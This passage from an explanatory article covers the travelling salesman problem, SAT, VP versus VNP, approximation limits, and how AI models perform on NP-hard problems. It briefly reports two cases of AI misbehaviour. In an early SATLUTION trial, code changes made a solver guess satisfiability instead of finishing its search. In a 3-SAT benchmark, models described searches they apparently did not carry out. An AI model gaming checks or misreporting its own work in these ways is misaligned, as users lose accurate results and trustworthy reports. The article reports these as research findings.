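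The TSP doesn't translate as compactly. The formula has to ensure that the tour is connected as well as that every city has exactly two roads, because two separate loops of three cities would satisfy the second rule alone. The obvious way is to record each city's position in the tour, which takes about log₂ n variables per city, or 360 variables in total for 60 cities. A translation that gives each of the 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible tours its own assignment can't use many fewer, because it needs at least 266. With n log n variables in place of n, the exponent in the new algorithms' running time becomes about n√(log n) log log n, which is more than n, so solving the TSP this way is slower than using Held–Karp.

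Gaspers (2026), in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, encountered the same obstacle with connected dominating set, the problem of finding the smallest connected group of vertices such that every other vertex is next to one of them. Encoding the connections takes about n log n variables, so the new bounds do not cover the problem, and his own algorithm takes about 1.6991ⁿ steps. However, Chen and colleagues cite an October 2026 manuscript whose title claims a randomised subexponential search for it. If that claim is right, connectivity alone is less of an obstacle than it seems. This would still not imply a subexponential algorithm for the general TSP, because n cities have n(n−1)/2 roads to choose from.

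As of early December 2026, no subexponential algorithm seems to have appeared for the general TSP or for Hamiltonian cycle on general graphs. Whether one exists is an open question, and the standard conjecture, which implied that none does, is probably false.

### The algebraic counterpart of P versus NP

In November 2026 the same companies announced a result in the opposite direction, a proof that certain calculations are hard. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979 that *VP* and *VNP*, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree grows polynomially and that circuits can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP is larger and includes sums of exponentially many terms when each term is easy to compute.

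The standard example is a pair of formulas for square tables of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. Cancellation between the plus and minus terms lets a computer find the determinant in fewer than 2,000 arithmetic operations. The permanent has no minus signs, and Valiant's conjecture implies that it has no comparable shortcut.

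Both companies published proofs on 23 November, with Anthropic about six hours ahead, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic's paper has about 70 pages and comes with some 73,000 lines of Lean. Its main claim, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, is that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. It makes a similar claim about a polynomial that adds up one term for every Hamiltonian cycle in a graph, and extends the limits to circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

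Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written proof checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. As with ETH, the checkers cannot confirm that the formal statements capture everything claimed in the paper. Aaronson is less worried about this and now presumes that any proof from these laboratories with a Lean certificate is correct unless he hears otherwise, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

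Even if the proofs are right, they don't show that P ≠ NP. An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary computer can also compare numbers, examine individual digits and choose its next step accordingly. Held–Karp, for instance, has to compare numbers to find minimums. A limit on arithmetic circuits therefore doesn't rule out a fast program that uses these other operations.

VNP is also closer to counting solutions than to deciding whether one exists, and counting can be much harder. If a table has a row for each man and a column for each woman, with a 1 where the two are willing to be paired and a 0 where they aren't, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone. Nobody knows a fast way to compute that number, but a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any such pairing exists.

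Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that, if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, a proof that NP-complete problems need more than polynomially many logic gates would also prove Valiant's conjecture. The converse is not known, so the algebraic problem was a natural one to solve first. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks that its solution may bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that they will probably need new methods. Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

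## How are travelling salesman problems with tens of thousands of cities solved in practice?

Held–Karp would need more than 10²⁴⁶⁹³ steps for 81,998 cities. Yet in March 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues finished proving that they had found a shortest walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea. (Stephen Cook, not William, showed that satisfiability is NP-complete.) The route takes 178 days to walk, and the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* states that no other order of the stops would be even a second faster.

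A heuristic first found a very good tour. A separate calculation then produced a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. The team kept raising that bound until it equalled the length of the tour found, which proved that tour optimal without going through all the possible tours.

### Lower bounds from fractional tours

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced the method for the lower bound in 1954. They gave each road between two cities a variable x, which is 1 if the tour uses the road and 0 if it doesn't. They then *relaxed* the problem by also letting x be a fraction between 0 and 1. This turns the task into a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers can do this quickly even with a great many variables. Every real tour is still a permitted solution, so the minimum can't be longer than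 the shortest tour.

The basic rule is that the values of the roads at each city add up to 2, one for arriving and one for leaving. This isn't enough. Suppose cities A, B and C lie on one bank of a river and D, E and F on the other, with cities on the same bank 1 apart and cities on opposite banks 5 apart. The cheapest solution consists of two separate triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, with a total length of 6. To exclude it, we add a *subtour constraint*, which requires the nine roads across the river to have a total value of at least 2:

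x(AD) + x(AE) + x(AF) + x(BD) + x(BE) + x(BF) + x(CD) + x(CE) + x(CF) ≥ 2.

Every tour satisfies this, because it has to cross the river and come back. The values of all the roads add up to 6, so if crossings account for at least 2 of that, the length is at least 4 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 14. The tour A–B–C–D–E–F–A has length 14, so we know it is a shortest tour without comparing all 60 possible tours.

Each way of dividing the cities into two groups has its own subtour constraint, so 60 cities have about 6 × 10¹⁷ of them. A solver therefore starts with none, finds one that the current solution violates, adds it and solves the program again. To find a violated constraint, it treats the value of each road as a capacity and looks for the division of the cities with the least capacity between the two sides. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that,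 for a closely related problem, this search takes polynomial time, and so does solving the relaxation with all its subtour constraints.

If the relaxation always produced a tour, P would equal NP, but its solution can contain fractions. We can see this by changing the distances so that cities on the same bank are 2 apart, the crossings A–D, B–E and C–F have length 1, and the other six crossings have length 3. The relaxation then gives each short crossing the value 1 and each road along a bank the value ½, for a total length of 9. This solution satisfies all the subtour constraints, but the shortest tour has length 10.

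The fractional solution uses exactly three crossings, and a tour must cross the river an even number of times. So every tour either leaves out a short crossing or uses a long one:

(1 − x(AD)) + (1 − x(BE)) + (1 − x(CF)) + (total value of the six long crossings) ≥ 1.

In the fractional solution the left side is 0. An inequality like this one, which every tour satisfies but the current solution violates, is a *cutting plane*. Any solution here has length 12, minus the value on the short crossings, plus the value on the long ones. The new inequality limits the difference between those two values to 2, so the lower bound rises to 10, the length of the shortest tour.

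If the solver can't find any more useful cutting planes, it picks a road and splits the problem in two, one part for the tours that use the road and one for those that don't. It discards a part as soon as that part's lower bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far. In the six-city example, splitting on A–B would also have been enough, because the relaxation gives at least 10 for both parts. Combining cutting planes with this splitting is called *branch-and-cut*. Concorde, the program that David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook began developing in the 1990s, uses this method.

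### Good tours from local search

The heuristics that find the tours usually start with any tour and improve it by replacing a few roads at a time. With the second set of distances, A–D–B–E–C–F–A has length 12. If we replace D–B and F–A, both of length 3, with D–F and A–B, both of length 2, we get A–D–F–C–E–B–A, which has length 10.

A search that exchanges only two roads at a time stops when no single exchange shortens the tour, even if a larger one would. In 1973, Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a better method, which builds up a larger exchange one road at a time. In the example, it could remove F–A (saving 3), add F–D (leaving a saving of 1), remove D–B (saving 4 more) and close the tour with B–A, for a final saving of 2. It could also continue from B instead. The method continues as long as the running saving is positive, then returns to the point where closing the tour saved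 the most, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how many roads to exchange. In tests on random points in the plane, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch found that two-road exchanges produced tours about 5 percent above the lower bound, and Lin–Kernighan about 2 percent.

The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun wrote LKH, a much stronger version that normally builds its chains from exchanges of five roads and considers only a few promising roads at each city. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes its best-known test, an instance with 1,904,711 populated places and Antarctic research bases. According to *Solving TSPs*, an archived version of the project's page, Concorde established a lower bound of 7,512,218,268 in 2007, and Helsgaun found a tour of length 7,515,772,107 in 2018. Nobody knows whether this tour is the shortest, but no tour can be more than 0.05 percent shorter.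 Helsgaun's first record tour, from 2003, was only 0.02 percent longer than the 2018 tour.

### From 49 cities to 85,900

Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson found a shortest tour of 49 American cities by hand. By the late 1980s, Manfred Padberg and Giovanni Rinaldi had solved a problem with 2,392 points. Concorde's developers found shortest tours of 13,509 American cities in 1998 and 15,112 German ones in 2001. The German tour took 22.6 years of computer time spread over 110 processors, according to University of Waterloo's *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP*. In 2004, they and Helsgaun found a shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden (University of Waterloo, *Optimal Tour of Sweden*).

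The largest instance that anyone has solved has 85,900 points and comes from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the computation to 2005 and 2006. It took about 136 years of processor time. No larger instance seems to have been solved since, but Cook's group has worked on a different kind of problem, in which the distances are travel times on real roads. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the five largest:

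| Year solved | Stops | Number | Subproblems after branching | Processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | US historic sites | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 2018 | UK pubs | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 2021 | Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 2024 | Japanese convenience stores | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
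| 2025 | South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

Calculating the 3.4 billion walking times between the Korean bars took 44 processor cores a day and a half. Within an hour of receiving them, Helsgaun had a tour less than 0.1 percent longer than the optimum. The next day he combined 47 tours into one that later turned out to be a shortest tour, so nearly all the remaining time went into proving that no tour was shorter.

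The number of subproblems fell so sharply because the team spent much longer on cutting planes and tried 16 ways of splitting a problem before choosing one. Cook leaves open whether the new strategy is that much better or the team was lucky on this instance, since the computations need too much computer time to repeat many times.

### Why this doesn't contradict NP-hardness

Concorde's answers are always exact, but there is no useful guarantee of how long it will take to find them. NP-hardness concerns only the worst instances, which may be rare in practice.

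The number of cities is a poor guide to how hard an instance is. A desktop computer took 0.88 seconds to compute a shortest hike over 383 Korean mountains (University of Waterloo, *More Tours of South Korea*), and a single core took less than a day to solve a chip-design instance with 8,197 points (University of Waterloo, *IDA8197*). But another chip-design instance, created in 2002 with 16,928 points, is listed as still open, with a best known tour of length 52,850 and a lower bound of 52,838 (University of Waterloo, *XIA16928*). For 71,009 places in China, the gap between the best known tour and the lower bound is about 0.02 percent (University of Waterloo, *Status of National TSP Instances*).

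Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a family of instances in the plane that are hard for Concorde even when small. Solving one with 200 cities takes several days of processor time, over a million times as long as an ordinary instance of that size. For random points in the plane, the subtour relaxation typically gives a length within 1 percent of the shortest tour's, so few cutting planes and little branching are needed. In Hougardy and Zhong's family, the shortest tour approaches 4/3 of the relaxation's length as the number of cities grows.

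### Approximation with a guarantee

LKH usually finds excellent tours but doesn't guarantee anything about them. An approximation algorithm has a guaranteed *approximation ratio*, an upper limit on the length of its tour divided by the length of the shortest one, for every instance. The most famous one for the TSP requires only that the distances are *metric*, meaning that a direct road is never longer than a detour through a third city. Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov found it independently in the 1970s. On the six cities with short crossings, it works like this:

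1. Find the shortest network that connects all the cities, a *minimum spanning tree*. One is A–D, B–E, C–F, A–B and B–C, with length 7. Removing any road from the best tour leaves a network that connects all the cities, so the tree is never longer than the best tour.
2. Find the cities where an odd number of the tree's roads meet, here B, D, E and F. There is always an even number of them, because each road has two ends.
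3. Pair up those cities at the lowest total length. Here the pairs are B–E and D–F, with length 3.
4. Add these roads to the tree. An even number of roads now meets at every city, so there is a round trip that uses each road once: A–B–E–B–C–F–D–A, with length 10.
5. Skip any city that the trip has already visited. This gives A–B–E–C–F–D–A, which also has length 10 and happens to be a shortest tour.

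Step 3 never adds more than half the length of the best tour. Visiting only the odd cities, in the order of the best tour, gives a loop no longer than that tour. Every other leg of the loop forms one pairing and the remaining legs form another, so one of the two is at most half as long as the loop. The tree and the pairs together are therefore at most 3/2 times as long as the best tour. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) contrasts this with the simpler method of using every road of the tree twice, which only guarantees a tour at most twice as long as the best one. In the example, the simpler method gives a round trip of length 14, and skipping the repeated cities shortens this to 12.

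For very large instances, even reading all the distances takes a long time. In *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*, Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026) proved that a randomised algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest metric tour to within a factor slightly below 2 while reading only a share of the distances that shrinks towards zero as the number of cities grows. The length of the minimum spanning tree alone can't give an estimate this accurate, because two sets of distances can have the same minimum spanning tree while one's shortest tour is nearly twice as long as the other's.

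For over forty years nobody could improve on 3/2 for metric distances in general. Then *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2020) showed that a randomised algorithm has a slightly lower ratio. The algorithm picks a random spanning tree instead of a minimum one, so that each road appears with probability close to its value in the subtour relaxation and the choice is otherwise as random as possible. On average, the tree is at most as long as the relaxation's solution, and pairing up its odd cities adds slightly less than half the length of the best tour.

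They could only prove an improvement of about 10⁻³⁶. *From Trees to Polynomials and Back Again* (Gurvits, Klein and Leake, 2023) raised this to 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴ with better estimates of the probabilities. The latest figure is 2.055 × 10⁻³⁰, from *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (Song, 2026), a September preprint that has not been peer reviewed. If the best tour were as long as the equator, this would lower the guaranteed maximum length by less than 10⁻²² metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Even so small an improvement matters because it shows that 3/2 isn't the limit. The algorithm may well be much better than anyone can prove.

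Many researchers expect that 4/3 is achievable. The *four-thirds conjecture* is that the shortest metric tour is never more than 4/3 times as long as the solution to the subtour relaxation (in the six-city example, it is 10/9 times as long). *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP* (Cook, Hougardy and Petrich, 2026) calculates the largest possible ratio exactly for more cities than before, but such calculations can't prove the conjecture for every number of cities. Even a proof wouldn't give the random-tree algorithm a ratio of 4/3, because *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) points to instances on which the algorithm does no better than 11/8.

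Much better guarantees are possible when the cities are points in the plane. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found *polynomial-time approximation schemes*, families of algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Arora's method draws a square around the cities and keeps dividing it into four smaller squares. A tour may cross the side of a square only at certain evenly spaced points, and only a limited number of times. Arora proved that if the grid is shifted at random, some tour that obeys these rules is probably at most 1 + ε times as long as the best one, where ε is the permitted error. The algorithm finds such a tour by filling in a table from the smallest squares to the largest. For n cities, this takes time n multiplied by a power of log n. The power grows like 1/ε, so halving ε roughly squares the factor that multiplies n. In practice,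 people use Lin–Kernighan methods instead because they are far faster.

### Limits on approximation

If the distances don't have to be metric, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a constant ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. The proof slightly changes the reduction from Hamiltonian cycle with distances 1 and 2. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a ratio of 10. For a graph with five vertices, we put the unlinked pairs 51 apart instead of 2. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the shortest tour has length 5, so the algorithm must return one no longer than 50. Any tour that uses an unlinked pair has length at least 55, so the algorithm returns a tour of length 50 or less exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. For larger graphs and other ratios, we only have to change the 51.

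These distances are far from metric, because a road of length 51 can have a detour of length 2. For metric distances a limit still exists, but it is much lower. The proofs start from Johan Håstad's theorem about systems of equations such as x + y + z = 1, where each variable is 0 or 1 and only the remainder after division by 2 counts. It is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than half. A reduction turns each equation into a *gadget*, a small piece of road network that lengthens the tour if its route through the gadget corresponds to a violated equation. The shortest tours in the two cases then differ by a fixed factor, and an algorithm with a ratio below that factor could distinguish them.

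In 1999 the best factor was 5381/5380, and by 2020 better gadgets had raised it to 117/116. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) raised it to 111/110 with a new gadget found by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. One gadget it found had 12 vertices and 20 edges, and checking it meant testing about 40 million conditions. People did the rest, including a new proof that split the reduction into parts so that finding a gadget became a separate, finite problem.

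Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee metric tours within 0.9 percent of the optimum. The previous limit was 0.86 percent. The best proven guarantee is still about 50 percent, and it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.9 and 50 percent can be closed. Helsgaun's first tour of the Korean bars was within 0.1 percent of the optimum, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem only rules out a guarantee for every instance.

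Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, studied distances that obey a stricter version of the metric rule. Travel times on a delivery route do so, for instance, if they include some time spent at every stop. They improved the approximation guarantee for all such distances and also proved a limit on it. When every distance is 1 or 2, as in the original Hamiltonian cycle reduction, an earlier algorithm has a ratio of 8/7, and they showed that getting below 2639/2634 is NP-hard.

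### Random 3-SAT

It is easier to study which instances are hard in 3-SAT, because we can generate random instances and adjust a single number. For n variables, we pick m clauses at random, each with three different variables, each negated with probability ½. The number we adjust is m/n, the number of clauses per variable.

Each clause excludes one assignment in eight, so the average number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m. This falls below 1 when m/n exceeds about 5.19, so above that ratio most large formulas are unsatisfiable. The change actually comes earlier, at about 4.26, because between the two values a few formulas with a huge number of solutions keep the average above 1. For large n, nearly all formulas are satisfiable at 4.0 clauses per variable and hardly any are at 4.5. The value 4.26 comes from experiments and physicists' calculations, while the proven bounds for 3-SAT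 are still only about 3.52 and 4.49.

In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how long a standard search program took at different ratios of clauses to variables. Formulas with few clauses were easy because they had so many solutions that the program seldom had to undo a choice. With many clauses, it reached contradictions after setting only a few variables. The difficult formulas were near the threshold, where there were few solutions or none, and the program often had to set many variables before it reached a contradiction.

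Satisfiable formulas can be solved even fairly close to the threshold. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina devised *survey propagation*, a method that finds solutions for a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable. Proving that a formula near the threshold has no solution is much harder, and the best programs struggle beyond several hundred variables. Formulas above the threshold are only relatively easy. Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above it, the usual kind of proof grows exponentially with n, though more slowly when there are more clauses.

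Both 4.0 and 4.26 clauses per variable give valid instances of the same NP-complete problem, and worst-case theory doesn't distinguish between them. Nor do random formulas tell us much about the ones engineers write, which have a lot of structure. (Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, so NP-hardness alone is of little use to it.)

### SAT solvers and the formulas that defeat them

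Companies routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs. They write a formula that describes a way for the chip to go wrong, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, that error can't occur. Solvers can often handle such formulas with millions of variables, thanks largely to *clause learning*, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in their solver GRASP in 1996.

Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not p, or not q, or r" and "not p, or not q, or not r". The solver sets p to true, then sets fifty unrelated variables, then q to true. The first clause now requires r to be true and the second requires it to be false. A simple search would change its latest choice, and might later reach the same conflict with other settings of the fifty variables. A clause-learning solver finds that p and q alone caused the conflict, adds the clause "not p, or not q" to the formula and undoes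 every choice made after p. It then sets q to false and never again sets both p and q to true.

SAT solvers have also settled mathematical questions. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

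A *resolution* step combines a clause containing r and a clause containing "not r" into one clause without r. When a basic clause-learning solver concludes that a formula is unsatisfiable, the clauses it has learned form a resolution proof. So if every resolution proof for a formula is exponentially long, the solver needs exponential time, however it chooses its variables. Unlike limits based on NP-hardness, this one doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

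The best-known example is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For 20 holes it has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, far fewer than a typical formula from chip design. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs that this is impossible grow exponentially with n, and solvers that rely on resolution alone get stuck well before 20 holes. Another example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which 31 dominoes can't cover because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Michael Alekhnovich showed that resolution proofs of this grow exponentially with the size of the board. A third family, due to Grigori Tseitin, requires an odd number of a graph's vertices to have an odd number of selected edges each, and the rest to have an even number. This is impossible because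 each edge has two ends, but Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that for suitable graphs resolution needs exponentially many steps to show it.

All three have short proofs that resolution can't express compactly. Cutting planes give a short proof for the pigeons. Each pigeon needs a hole, so the variables add up to at least n + 1, and each hole takes at most one pigeon, so they add up to at most n. Some solvers therefore add counting, symmetry or parity arguments to clause learning. But some unsatisfiable formulas have no short cutting-plane proofs either, as Pavel Pudlák showed in 1997. Nobody knows whether any proof method gives short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. If one did, the "no" answers to every NP-complete problem would have short certificates too.

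## What do AI systems achieve on NP-hard problems?

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions, and the computer can process all the positions at once. A longer text adds positions to each layer, but the number of layers is fixed.

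For this reason, theorists mostly compare transformers with logic circuits of fixed depth, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The relevant class, *TC⁰*, contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, where a gate may have any number of inputs and may take a majority vote among them. TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

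*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier results showing that a transformer answering in a single pass can only solve problems in TC⁰. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), this also holds for the softmax attention that practical models use, up to a vanishingly small error. TC⁰ circuits can check a proposed tour by adding up its distances and comparing the total with a limit. But most researchers expect that they can't even decide whether a map of one-way roads has a route from A to B, which an ordinary computer does quickly. This is unproven, and nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of NP.

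### What a chain of thought adds

A model can do more if it writes out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, and reads them back before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens of such text. Each token records one step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer finds the symbol on the current square of the tape by using attention to look up the last step at which the machine wrote there.

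How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. If the chain grows only as log n for an input of length n, the model probably still can't solve the one-way road problem. With about n tokens, it can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

It can't solve more than that because running a network of fixed size polynomially many times takes only polynomial time. If a chain of thought of polynomial length gave the right answer to every 3-SAT instance, the model would itself be a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and P would equal NP. (Models often pick their tokens partly at random, but a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be almost as surprising.)

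A model could, in principle, carry out the Held–Karp algorithm in an exponentially long chain of thought. At one token per step and 100 tokens a second, it would need seven weeks to solve a travelling salesman problem with 20 cities.

The proof that transformers can solve every problem in P assumes an idealised network. Numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. Attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest, and a position can't attend to itself. The network can also normalise selected parts of its internal data separately, which standard designs don't do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result with fixed precision, but for a network whose internal vectors grow with the length of the text.

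Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. They also allow texts of any length, while a real model has a fixed limit (Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens). The upper limit on what transformers can solve doesn't depend on the special assumptions about attention and normalisation but, like NP-hardness, it applies only to solving every instance exactly.

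### Models that reason in text

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) report the most detailed recent test on 3-SAT. They gave more than 2,700 formulas to 12 models, the newest being GPT-5 from 2025, and asked whether each formula was satisfiable and, if so, for a satisfying assignment. One experiment used 1,600 random formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, a range that includes the satisfiability threshold of 4.26.

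Many of the models classified nearly every formula as satisfiable, which gives a high score at 3.5 clauses per variable because almost every formula there is satisfiable. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of slightly different formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if a model got both right. By this measure, even the best models had very limited ability above about 25 variables. They did much better on 2-SAT, which has only two items per clause and can be solved in polynomial time. GPT-5 and a few other reasoning models scored very well on 2-SAT formulas with more than 50 variables.

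The models also had to report how often they chose a value for a variable. A conventional solver makes far more choices near the threshold, but the models' counts showed no such peak, so the models were apparently not carrying out the search they described.

Newer models may handle larger problems better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on writing logical proofs, a related but different task. GPT-5's accuracy fell below 40 percent on the longest problems, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect by one of the test's measures.

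The instances in such tests are far smaller than those that conventional software such as Concorde can solve. The hardest travelling salesman problems in *Forge* (2026), which trains language models on NP-hard tasks, have 45 to 55 cities, and its largest graphs have 40 to 50 vertices.

### Models that write and run programs

A language model can hand the search to conventional software, either by writing a program or by describing the problem in a solver's input format. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Duchnowski and colleagues in which a simple greedy rule matched or beat most language models on graph colouring, the TSP and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit). But GPT-4o beat the greedy rule on the TSP and the knapsack problem when it passed them to an integer-programming solver.

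*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning in text with writing code for a solver on ten kinds of planning problem at increasing sizes, including the TSP, bin packing and job-shop scheduling (ordering tasks on several machines so that everything finishes as early as possible). It used ten instances of each kind and size, and counted an answer as correct if its value was within 0.1 percent of the optimum. As the problems grew, the accuracy of both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell substantially when they reasoned in text, but stayed high or fell only slightly when they wrote code for a solver. An arithmetic tool improved the text-only models' individual calculations, but their answers still violated constraints on the problem as a whole.

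About 17 percent of the programs GPT-5.1 wrote for the TSP failed to run. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did better on small instances when it answered in text than when it wrote code, because 77 percent of its TSP programs failed. When the code did run, the main source of error was incorrectly stated constraints. The solver also still faces the exponential worst case and may run out of time.

The newest models appear in a benchmark by Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*. It pairs each of 12 NP-complete problems with a similar one in P, such as colouring a graph with three colours and with two. The model writes one Python program for each problem statement and gets credit only if the program passes every test case. These are the results, in percent, for the two strongest models on some of the pairs and on average:

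| NP-complete problem / similar problem in P | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 3-colouring / 2-colouring | 52.4 / 100 | 55.1 / 99.5 |
| 3-SAT / 2-SAT | 76.9 / 97.4 | 30.1 / 81.2 |
| Job-shop scheduling / two-machine flow shop | 87.4 / 100 | 89.3 / 100 |
| Exact cover by sets of three / by sets of two | 46.4 / 95.1 | 47.3 / 92.3 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 68.4 / 94.4 | 62.6 / 90.5 |

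Exponential running time explains only a small part of this gap. When the time limit was raised from one second to ten, the average score of the 12 models on the NP-complete problems rose only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent. Of the failed test cases on these problems, 44 percent were crashes, 33 percent wrong answers, and only 23 percent ran out of time. The benchmark's own reference programs solve all the test cases, so the instances are small enough for exact methods. Exact programs for NP-complete problems are probably just harder to write correctly.

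The problem statements are also deliberately difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrote each one as a practical story, without the familiar textbook wording, to make four other models fail. Between the original statements and the final rewrites, the 12 models' average score fell from 61 to 42 percent on the NP-complete problems and from 86 to 56 percent on the others. Human checkers found that about 4 percent of a sample of the rewrites had changed the problem or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those, but the unchecked rewrites probably include a few more. The 12 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

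### AI systems that design algorithms

A model can improve the algorithm that solves a problem instead of solving instances one at a time. An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. A language model writes many versions of a short function, a program scores them, and the best versions go into the next prompt as examples. One of its tasks was to pack items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch found a rule that uses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small, useless gaps. On test sets of 100,000 items, this rule used 0.03 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.8 percent for best fit. The difference was much smaller on the easiest standard benchmark, at 5.3 percent compared with 5.8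 percent, and best fit is a very simple baseline.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can work on whole programs of several hundred lines. Besides its gadget for the TSP, it produced a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This task is a kind of bin packing in which each machine has limited processor time and memory. Google said the rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity compared with the rule it replaced.

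NVIDIA's SATLUTION, described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to entire SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. The system then checked that the new solver compiled and gave correct answers, including a machine-checkable proof whenever it reported that a formula was unsatisfiable. Solvers that passed ran on 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes, and the results guided the next cycle.

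These checks were necessary. In an early trial of 20 cycles, before the team wrote rules for the models, seven cycles failed and eight more produced much slower solvers. Some changes made a solver guess that a formula was satisfiable instead of finishing the search.

The team then tested the final solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which the system had not seen, allowing 5,000 seconds for each. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344, while the competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331. This was the team's own test, not an official entry, and on the competition's hardware the winner and runner-up had solved 327 and 321. Yu and colleagues describe the winners as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) points out that the developers of the 2025 winner had also used language models to optimise it, so the comparison is partly between AI-assisted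 solvers.

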